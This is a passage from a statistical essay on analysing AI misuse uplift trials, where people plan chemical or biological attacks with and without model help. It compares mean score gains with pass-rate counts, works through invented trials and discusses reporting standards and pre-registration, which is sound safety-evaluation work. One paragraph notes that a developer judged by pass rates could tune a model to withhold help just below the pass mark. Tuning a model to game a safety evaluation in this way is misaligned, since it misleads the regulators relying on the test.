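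Counting responders doesn't solve the problem that made regulators want it. A significant difference in response rates shows only that the true difference is probably not zero, so in a large enough trial, a trivial difference in response rates can be significant just as easily as a trivial difference in averages. Researchers could instead test whether the gain exceeds a stated minimum, but Snapinn and Jiang think they rarely do because it takes more participants. If the true gain is twice the minimum, testing against the minimum instead of zero takes four times as many people. Amazon didn't need the extra participants because it compared only the measured gain with its minimum.

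*Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, an article about Alzheimer's drugs, adds that a tiny effect can produce many responders by moving borderline patients past the pass mark. Suppose people on a placebo lose 4.5% of their weight on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a drug adds half a point to everyone's loss. The share who lose at least 5%, and so count as responders, rises from 40% to 50%, although the drug takes only an extra half a kilogram off a person weighing 100 kg.

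### How much information a pass mark discards

The cost in participants follows from a short calculation. Suppose each arm has $n$ people, scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and AI raises everyone's score by a small amount $d$. The difference between the two averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Dividing the gain by this error gives the strength of the signal:

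$$\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

Now count passes instead. If the mark lies $z$ standard deviations above the average and a share $p$ of people pass, the risk difference is approximately the gain times the density of scores at the mark, or $(d/\sigma)\,\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. Its standard error is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, so the signal is

$$\frac{d}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

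The signal grows with the square root of $n$, so the number of people needed depends on its square. Squaring the ratio of the two signals gives the share of the information that the pass count keeps:

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

| Share who pass | Information kept | Participants needed, compared with a test of averages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |
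| 1% | 7% | 14 times |
| 0.1% | 1% | 88 times |

The first row fits Altman and Royston's remark that splitting people at the median loses as much power as discarding a third of the data. Snapinn and Jiang's sample sizes also fit. They calculate that a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations needs 526 people per arm if it compares averages, and 827 if it counts passes at a mark midway between the two arms' averages. If the mark is so high that only 1.8% of one arm and 2.9% of the other pass, the trial needs 4,053 people per arm.

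Misuse trials tend to fall in the lower rows of the table. OpenAI's unaided experts had a 4% pass rate on the formulation task, and at that rate a trial that counts passes needs about five times as many participants as one that compares average scores. A low completion rate also weakened Active Site's laboratory trial.

Researchers can avoid most of the loss by using more categories. Altman and Royston note that using four or five groups loses little information. By the same kind of calculation, four equal-sized groups keep 86% of the information and five keep 90%. Ordinal regression, which Hong and colleagues used on Active Site's data, is appealing for this reason.

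But these percentages describe how well each method detects *any* effect of AI. If only 1% of people pass, a comparison of averages gets nearly all its information from people who would fail with or without the model. That is harmless if everyone gains equally, because a rise in the average then guarantees a rise in passes. Snapinn and Jiang point out that the two tests then have the same null hypothesis. If gains are unequal, the average can rise while passes stay the same, so even a powerful test of the average can't establish that more people pass.

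### When a few people get most of the gain

Two hypothetical models are compared on the ten-point scale, with a pass mark of 8. Unaided scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. One model adds 0.2 points to everyone's score, and the other adds 4 points to one person in twenty and nothing to anyone else.

| | Everyone gains 0.2 points | One in twenty gains 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | 0.2 | 0.2 |
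| Passes without AI | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Passes with AI | 0.26% | 4.3% |
| People per arm to detect the gain in average | about 530 | about 730 |
| People per arm to detect the gain in passes | about 28,000 | about 260 |

(The last two rows use a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% level.)

Counting passes takes too many participants to be practical when a model raises everyone's score equally. If the gains are concentrated in a few people, it takes about a third as many participants as comparing averages, because so few people pass unaided that almost every pass in the AI arm is due to the model. Judged by mean gain alone, both models would seem nearly useless, although the one with concentrated gains multiplies passes by more than thirty.

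Snapinn and Jiang accept that this can happen. They describe two arms with the same average but different spreads, where counting responders would be more powerful. They add that such results are hard to interpret, since some patients may have benefited while others were harmed, and they advise looking at several pass marks. *Pregabalin in fibromyalgia*, an analysis of individual patients' records, supports responder analysis more strongly. It found large differences in response between patients, and recommends the method for outcomes such as pain and sleep, though not for every outcome.

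Large differences between patients don't prove that the drug affected them differently, because patients also vary on a placebo. To show that, as the Alzheimer's article explains, researchers would have to give each person both drug and placebo, preferably more than once. Uplift trials can rarely do this, because someone who has solved a task with AI already knows the answer. In a trial with separate arms, a wider spread of scores in one arm can hint that the effect differs between people. In the example, the model that helps one person in twenty raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.3.

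### Whether an average predicts the extremes

If all scores usually shifted together, researchers could measure the average with little effort and work out the number of passes from it. For decades, epidemiologists have examined a similar idea, that the number of people with a disease depends on the average health of everyone else.

Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, compared samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. ("Deviant" here means only having an extreme measurement.) They calculated each population's average measurement and the share of people above a high cut-off, then the correlation between the two across populations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

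| Measure | High cut-off | Correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol intake | 300 ml a week | 0.97 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 30 | 0.94 |
| Blood pressure | 140 mm Hg | 0.85 |
| Sodium intake | 250 mmol a day | 0.78 |

Rose and Day concluded that such distributions "move up and down as a whole". The correlations are strong, but some correlation is inevitable because the average includes the extreme values. Rose and Day checked for this by leaving out the high values. *Correlation between mean body mass index in the population and prevalence*, a study of 26 Brazilian capitals, did the same check for obesity, and the correlation became weak or vanished, except among women, for whom it was moderate. Cities within one country may differ too little in average weight for a fair test, but the result suggests that the upper end of the distribution moved partly independently of the rest.

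The average also seems to predict some extremes less well than others. Razak, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys*, used data on more than 500,000 women in 65 low- and middle-income countries. Average BMI accounted for 93% of the variation between countries in obesity, but only 38% of the variation in severe underweight. A one-unit rise in average BMI went with 4.2 percentage points more obesity and 0.32 points less severe underweight. This thirteenfold difference would be expected if far more women are near the cut-off for obesity than the one for severe underweight. The rarity of severe underweight may also partly explain its weaker correlation with average BMI, though Razak and colleagues still found a weaker relationship at the lower end when they compared conditions that were about equally common.

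The spread of a distribution can also change over time. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women* reports that in 37 low- and middle-income countries the heaviest women gained much more weight than the lightest, so the spread grew along with the average. Zhou, Bentham and colleagues (2018), in *Contributions of mean and shape of blood pressure distribution to worldwide trends*, pooled 1,018 studies of 88.6 million people and found that shifts in the average were the main reason raised blood pressure became more or less common. But after they allowed for differences in the average, the share of people with raised blood pressure still differed by 3 to 5 percentage points between regions. One likely reason is medication, which doctors give mostly to people whose blood pressure is already high, so it shrinks the upper tail while barely changing the average. A model that helped mainly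 the strongest participants would instead enlarge the upper tail, also with little change in the average.

An error of 3 to 5 points is tolerable when about a quarter of adults have the condition. In a trial where 5% of people succeed, the error could be as large as the success rate. Rose and Day also compared 52 populations on the same measurements, whereas there are far fewer published uplift trials, and they use different tasks and rubrics. Nobody yet knows how well an average score predicts passes in these trials.

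### Proficiency rates in schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, applied a pass mark to American schools on a large scale. States judged schools mainly by the percentage of pupils who reached a score called "proficient", with a goal of 100%. Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"* that changes in this percentage depend heavily on where the pass mark is set.

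According to Brookings' *The NAEP proficiency myth*, the average eighth-grade score on a national mathematics test rose from 263 in 1990 to 282 in 2015. The test has three pass marks, so the same rise appears as three different gains in the share of students who pass.

| Mark | Reached it in 1990 | Reached it in 2015 | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52% | 71% | 19 points | 1.4 |
| Proficient | 15% | 33% | 18 points | 2.2 |
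| Advanced | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 |

If scores followed a bell curve of constant width, these changes would imply that pupils improved by 0.5 standard deviations at the Basic mark, 0.6 at Proficient and 0.65 at Advanced. So the whole distribution shifted by roughly the same amount, and rounding could explain much of the remaining difference. The gains in percentages differ mainly because few pupils were near the Advanced mark.

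The choice of pass mark can even reverse which group appears to improve more. Suppose one group of pupils averages a full standard deviation above another, and both improve by half a standard deviation. If the pass mark is the stronger group's original average, the stronger group's pass rate rises from 50% to 69% and the weaker group's from 16% to 31%, so the gap widens from 34 to 38 percentage points. If the pass mark is the weaker group's original average, the stronger group's pass rate rises from 84% to 93% and the weaker group's from 50% to 69%, so the gap narrows from 34 to 24 points. Similarly, in a trial comparing experts with novices, experts could appear to gain more from AI under a hard pass mark and novices under an easy one, even if their scores rose equally.

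A pass mark can also change behaviour. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examined Chicago's public schools after the 2002 law and after similar local reforms in 1996. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least advantaged. A rise in the city's average would have hidden this difference. Teachers may have concentrated on pupils who could plausibly reach the mark. Ho's *Beyond the Bubble* describes growing evidence of the same pattern and notes that pupils near the pass mark are said to be "on the bubble".

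The developer of a model tested in an uplift trial may have a target to meet, as a teacher might with a school test. If regulators judged the model by the share of people who score 8 or more, its developer would have a reason to make it withhold the help that raises scores from 7 to 8. Regulators should want this if plans start to work only at 8. But if plans that score 7 work almost as often as those that score 8, the developer would have improved the result without reducing the danger much.

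### Which objections apply to weapons

Much of the case against responder analysis assumes that nothing special happens at the pass mark. Nobody's health changes suddenly when their weight loss reaches 5%, so a drug that nudges one patient in ten past that point has achieved very little. With a weapon, the borderline cases matter most, because even a slight improvement in a plan is serious if it turns one failed attack in ten into a success.

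Snapinn and Jiang allow for such cases. When a test value decides whether a patient goes into hospital or has surgery, they consider response rates highly relevant despite the loss of statistical power, and they suggest that researchers might count the admissions or operations themselves. A successful attack is an event comparable to an admission or operation.

No trial measures successful attacks, however, and many pass marks for written plans are set by convention, like the 5% mark for weight loss. OpenAI's mark of 8 out of 10 is one of these, so the objections about near misses and convenient marks apply fully to it. They apply less to the UK AI Security Institute's mark for a feasible protocol, and least to a captured flag or a laboratory product. Even the success of a real attack is partly a matter of degree. Under Amazon's mark of 100 casualties, an attack that harms 100 people counts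 the same as one that harms 10,000.

Using a pass mark loses the same amount of statistical power whether the mark is real or arbitrary. This is a problem for uplift trials because the result that bears most directly on risk is usually the harder one to measure. For drug trials, Snapinn and Jiang propose testing first for any effect, usually on the full score, and then judging its importance from the average and from response rates at several marks.

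That order needs to change for misuse trials. When a drug trial finds no significant effect on the average, the company has failed to show that its drug works, which it has the burden of proving. The same result in a misuse trial doesn't show that the developer's model is safe, because the gains may have gone to a few people. With 260 people in each arm, a trial of the invented model that helps one person in twenty would detect the rise in passes nine times out of ten, but would detect the rise in the average only about half the time.

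## Ways to report a trial so that both quantities can be seen

Researchers can calculate both the average score and the number of successes from the same graded plans. A small invented trial shows what each way of reporting adds. The scale runs from 0 to 10, the success threshold is 8, and each arm has ten people. The control arm has only the internet, one AI arm has Model A, and the other has Model B.

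| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Control | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| Model A | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 |
| Model B | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 8, 8 |

Scores are generally higher with Model A than in the control arm, but nobody reaches 8. With Model B, scores match the control arm's except that the top two are 8s instead of 6s.

| | Control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
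| Mean gain (95% interval) | | 1.4 (0.2 to 2.6) | 0.4 (−1.4 to 2.2) |
| Share scoring 8 or more | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Best plan | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Average distance below 8 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Crossing probability from a bell curve | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5% |

Model A looks more helpful by average score and by distance from the threshold, and Model B looks more helpful by everything else.

### The mean gain and its interval

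The interval for the mean gain depends on the standard deviation $s$ of the scores in each arm, which is 1.5 for the control arm, 1.1 for Model A and 2.2 for Model B:

$$\text{mean gain} \pm 2.12\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{AI}}^2}{10}+\frac{s_{\text{control}}^2}{10}}$$

(The multiplier of 2.12 is for groups of this size. It falls towards 1.96 as groups grow.)

Model A's gain is statistically significant because its interval excludes zero, but Model B's gain is not significant. A reader who saw only these figures would worry about Model A and not Model B, although only Model B's users wrote plans that reached the threshold. A minimum-gain rule like Amazon's would also flag only Model A, whose gain exceeds one point, a tenth of this scale.

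Comparing ranks instead of averages doesn't help. For plans written from scratch, Gupta and colleagues used a rank test, which measures how often a person with AI outscores a person without it. Counting ties as half, that happens 76% of the time with Model A and 52% with Model B, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Model B's two 8s beat every score in the control arm, but two 7s would have too, so the rank test would have given the same result.

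### Crossing rates at several marks

Here are the crossing rates for four marks.

| Mark | Control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 6 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

With a pass mark of 5 or 6, only Model A seems to help. At 7 the models tie, and at 8 only Model B helps. Someone who chose the pass mark after seeing the scores could make either model look harmless.

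Crossing rates are also sensitive to small disagreements between graders. If a stricter grader had given Model B's two best plans 7 instead of 8, the crossing rate would have fallen from 20% to zero, while the mean gain would have halved from 0.4 to 0.2. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues brought in another grader only when two scores on an 11-point scale differed by at least 3. A plan that got a 7 and a 9 would therefore have kept its average of 8. It would help to report how many plans cross the threshold according to one grader but not another.

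### Two successes against none

Two people crossed with Model B and none without it. Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used for the laboratory trial, asks how often chance would produce this result if the model made no difference. In that case the same two people would have scored 8 in either arm, and the only question is how often random assignment would put both of them in the Model B arm:

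$$p = \frac{\binom{10}{2}}{\binom{20}{2}} = \frac{45}{190} \approx 0.24$$

There are 190 ways to choose two people out of twenty, and in 45 of them both are in the Model B arm. The one-sided p-value is therefore 45/190, or about 0.24, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with Model B having no effect. They are also compatible with a wide range of other effects, since the 95% interval for the risk difference runs from about 11 percentage points worse with Model B to 51 points better. The result therefore doesn't show that Model B is safe.

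The trial also had little chance of finding an effect. With no successes in the control arm, at least four of the ten people with AI would have to succeed for the result to be significant. If Model B enabled 20% of people to succeed and nobody could succeed without it, the trial would reach that number only 12% of the time. A trial would need about 33 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

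Model A's result is even less informative. With no successes in either arm the p-value is 1, the most reassuring value possible, but the interval for the risk difference still extends 28 points in each direction. (As with Reflection's ten Beam users, ten failures are compatible with a crossing probability of up to 26%.)

To show that a model is safe, a developer has to show that the upper end of the interval is below the largest increase it would tolerate. A high p-value can't show this, and small trials produce high p-values almost automatically.

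### The share at or above every score

Researchers can go beyond four marks and calculate, for every score on the scale, the share of each arm that reached it. They can draw each arm's results as a curve that starts at 100% and falls as the score rises.

Model B's curve follows the control arm's up to a score of 6. The control curve then drops to zero, while Model B's stays at 20% through 7 and 8. Model A's curve is above the control curve from 3 to 7, and both are at zero at 8.

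These curves contain both of the quantities that a reader needs. The gap between two curves at the threshold is the risk difference. When scores are whole numbers, the gaps at all the scores from 1 to 10 add up to the mean gain:

$$\text{mean gain} = \sum_{k=1}^{10}\Big[P_{\text{AI}}(S \ge k) - P_{\text{control}}(S \ge k)\Big]$$

This works because a person who scores 5 has reached five marks (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5), so counting the marks each person reached gives back their score. Model A's gaps are 20, 40, 40, 20 and 20 percentage points at the scores from 3 to 7, which add up to 140% of a point, or 1.4. Model B's gaps are 20 points at 7 and 20 at 8, or 0.4 in total. (If scores can be fractions, the mean gain is the area between the curves.)

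The mean gain is a poor guide to the risk difference because, as the formula shows, it gives equal weight to the gaps at every score, and most scores are below the threshold. A reader who has the curve can see at which scores the gain occurred, and can read off the risk difference at a threshold they prefer, such as 7.

Hong and colleagues published curves of this kind for four laboratory tasks, with steps in place of scores.

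With ten people per arm, each person moves the curve by 10 percentage points, so small gaps mean little. Readers may also focus on the widest gap, which has the same problem as choosing a mark after seeing the results. The curves compare groups, so they can't show which people gained. Model B may have raised the two strongest people's scores from 6 to 8, or it may have raised two weaker people's scores by more and lowered other people's.

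### The best plans and the distance still to go

If a few capable people account for most of the danger, it makes sense to compare the top scores in each arm. The 90th percentile, the score that only a tenth of people exceed, is 6 in the control arm, 7 with Model A and 8 with Model B. Here it equals the best score because the top two people in each arm tied. The upper quartile is 5, 6 and 5, so it shows no difference between Model B and the control arm. The percentile has to be high enough to capture gains among the most capable people, but the higher it is, the fewer people the result depends on.

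The best score also depends on the size of the group. If control scores followed a bell curve, the best of ten people would score about 6.3 on average and the best of a hundred about 7.7, even though the larger group was no more able. Best scores are therefore comparable only between arms of the same size.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) recommends reporting the maximum score from repeated runs of a model on a test, because a single dangerous answer could do great harm. In an uplift trial, however, a high score may come from the person and not the model, as Reflection's unexplained 56 showed, so the report needs to describe how the person achieved it.

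Researchers can also measure how far each plan fell short of the threshold. The average shortfall is 4.0 points in the control arm, 2.6 with Model A and 3.6 with Model B. When nobody scores above the threshold, as here, the average shortfall is the threshold minus the average score, so it adds no information beyond the mean gain. Averaging over only the people who failed is worse, because leaving out the two who succeeded with Model B makes the model look as if it lowered scores. The eight who failed with Model B were 4.5 points short on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten who failed without it.

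Counting the people close to the threshold is more useful. Four people with Model A were within two points of it, compared with two in the control arm and none of those who failed with Model B. But a point may represent different amounts of work at different places on the scale. Graders could state how many corrections each of the best few plans needed, much as Anthropic's graders counted critical errors.

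### A crossing probability from a fitted curve

When nobody crosses the threshold, researchers can still estimate the probability of crossing it by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. The usual choice is a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation as the scores. The threshold is 2.4 standard deviations above Model A's average and 1.7 above Model B's, so the bell curve gives crossing probabilities of 0.8% and 5%. The observed rates were 0% and 20%.

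For Model A, where no users succeeded, the curve gives a small, plausible probability of success. For Model B, where two of ten users succeeded, it gives a probability of one in twenty. The curve predicts that about 23% of Model B's users would score 6 or 7, but none did. Their scores look more like two separate groups, one averaging 3.5 and the other scoring 8. Fitting two groups would match the data better, but it would mean estimating the second group's average and spread from two people.

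If graders round to whole numbers, an 8 could represent anything from 7.5 upwards. Measuring the bell curve from 7.5 instead of 8 raises the estimated chance of success from 0.8% to 2.5% for Model A and from 5% to 8% for Model B. Ten scores are too few to show which estimates are right, because the estimates depend on the far end of the curve, where there is hardly any data.

Fitted probabilities are still worth reporting if the observed count appears next to them and researchers chose the shape in advance. Showing the result for a second plausible shape would let readers see how much depends on that choice. (Ordinal regression, used in the laboratory trial, avoids assuming a bell curve but makes an assumption of its own about how AI affects each step.)

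### Why the mean is still worth reporting

The mean gain can show scores moving towards the threshold before anyone has crossed it, for example when each successive model raises every score by the same number of points.

| Points the successor adds | Crossing rate after Model A | Crossing rate after Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% |

Model B is more dangerous now, but after a two-point improvement, Model A's successor would be twice as dangerous as Model B's. Readers can get a hint of this from Model A's mean gain, which a trial with only ten people per arm distinguished from zero, but not from the crossing rate, which is zero with or without Model A.

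A warning about the next model is especially valuable because trials are slow. In its essay on the laboratory trial, METR noted that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. By the time researchers publish a result, people may already be using a better model than the one in the trial.

The mean score is only sometimes a useful warning that people are nearing the threshold. With Model B, it rose by just 0.4, although two people had already crossed the threshold. The mean can also rise because the weakest people improved from very poor plans to poor ones, which brings nobody near the threshold. Reporting the share of people who scored 6 or more alongside the mean would distinguish this case from one where the gain reached people who were fairly close. With Model A, that share doubled from 20% to 40%, so the gain did reach such people.

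Comparing mean scores across models also requires the same rubric, the same time limit and similar participants. Anthropic changed the time limit between its virology trials. A developer that wants an early warning would do better to keep one trial unchanged for several models, even if it also runs harder ones.

### What published guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed standard for reports of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues wrote its 28 criteria for tests in which a model answers questions on its own, and they warn that meeting them is not enough for an uplift trial. Reviewers give each criterion one point, half a point or none. The score reflects how well a developer reported its tests, so a report on a dangerous model can score highly.

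A report of an uplift trial should give confidence intervals and state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent. It should describe how closely graders agreed and whether the team disagreed about what the results meant. It should also include a forecast of how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model. The mean gain is useful evidence for this forecast.

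The criterion on summary statistics fits uplift trials less well. McCaslin and colleagues suggest reporting the average, the maximum or both, and encourage a plot of the full distribution without requiring one. Under their detailed checklist, a report has to justify its choice of statistic only if it uses something other than the average share of questions solved or a similar figure. That default is reasonable for a question-and-answer test, where the average share solved is a success rate. But when experts grade plans from 0 to 10, the average grade is not a success rate, so a trial that followed the default could omit the crossing rate.

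The two quantities are easy to confuse. In one of the standard's sample passages, an imaginary developer would raise its risk rating if several conditions held, including a "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points". This could mean that the share of people who succeed rises by 30 percentage points, or that the average score rises by 30% of the scale. In the invented trial, Model A raises the average score by 14 points but doesn't change the success rate, while Model B raises the average score by 4 points and the success rate by 20.

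McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on reporting uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. They recommend describing how participants were recruited, what AI training everyone received, and what the trial was and was not large enough to show. They also refer researchers to medical guidelines such as CONSORT, which recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects. Following that recommendation is probably the most direct way to get from existing guidance to a published risk difference.

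Other guidance focuses on how researchers run the trial. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, a 2025 checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues includes registering the analysis in advance and providing baseline scores for comparison. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, RAND's edition of their interviews with 16 practitioners, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe shared libraries of standard tasks as one emerging solution. If several developers used the same task and rubric, readers could compare curves from different trials, which is currently almost impossible.

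*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends describing participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the model. Those details help readers judge whether a trial included people near the threshold. Gupta and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards institute, has advised that tests should imitate the way people would actually use a model. That advice concerns the test's design and doesn't settle which results to publish.

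Developers have been slow to meet even the existing standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which did not exist when they were written. Gupta and colleagues, citing the work on STREAM, wrote that no report had met its criteria.

### Fixing thresholds before the results

Researchers should choose a threshold before they see any scores, because the choice can change which model looks safe. In the invented trial, Model B looks safe at a threshold of 6, while Model A looks safe at a threshold of 8.

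Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a report earns full credit only if it states whether the developer set its score thresholds before or after the test. It should also say what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating, and whether the developer had registered those conditions publicly or with a credible third party, not just internally.

Researchers need to register a rule for turning the results into a decision, as well as a threshold for individual plans. Writing the rule can expose problems before anyone recruits a participant. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards unless the upper end of the interval for the risk difference is below 10 percentage points. With ten people per arm and no successes in either, the upper end is 28 points. The model would therefore fail even with the result the developer would most hope for, so the developer would know in advance that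 it needed a larger trial.

A registered threshold can still be a poor one. Gupta and colleagues consulted experts before setting cut-offs of 10% for their test of expert-level instruction and 70% for their test of interactive instruction, but the model exceeded both for every weapon type, so neither test helped to identify where there was material uplift.

Developers may also have good reasons to change a threshold later. Gupta and colleagues expect theirs to need recalibration as models improve, and McCaslin and colleagues allow a change after registration if the developer acknowledges it. Such changes are less worrying if the developer publishes the whole curve, because readers can apply the new threshold to old trials and the old threshold to new ones. If a developer publishes only the share above its current threshold, each change makes earlier results harder to compare with later ones.

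### How much secrecy allows

Some details of these trials could help an attacker, and Paskov and colleagues found that published results often leave out important methods for safety reasons. Of the 16 studies they discussed, nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, because of security or commercial concerns.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the plans themselves and for the detailed rubric, which is in effect a list of what a working plan must contain. Scores on individual rubric items are also sensitive, because they could show which steps most people fail and which ones a model helps with. Total scores reveal much less. Knowing that ten people scored 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 8 and 8 doesn't show anyone how to write a plan that scores 8. Developers could usually publish the number of people at each total score, and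 readers could calculate the mean gain, the crossing rates and the curve from those numbers.

In a small trial, colleagues might recognise participants if a report listed each person's degree, job and experience with AI next to their score. Researchers can instead summarise the backgrounds of each arm, but then readers can't tell whether Model B's two 8s came from the two people with the most training.

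An outside body can check details that are too hazardous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such details without losing credit if the developers share them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that party's statement about them. For an uplift trial, the developer could give the institute the plans, the rubric and the individual scores. The institute could then confirm how many people crossed the threshold, how many corrections the best plan needed, and whether the developer had set the threshold before seeing the results.
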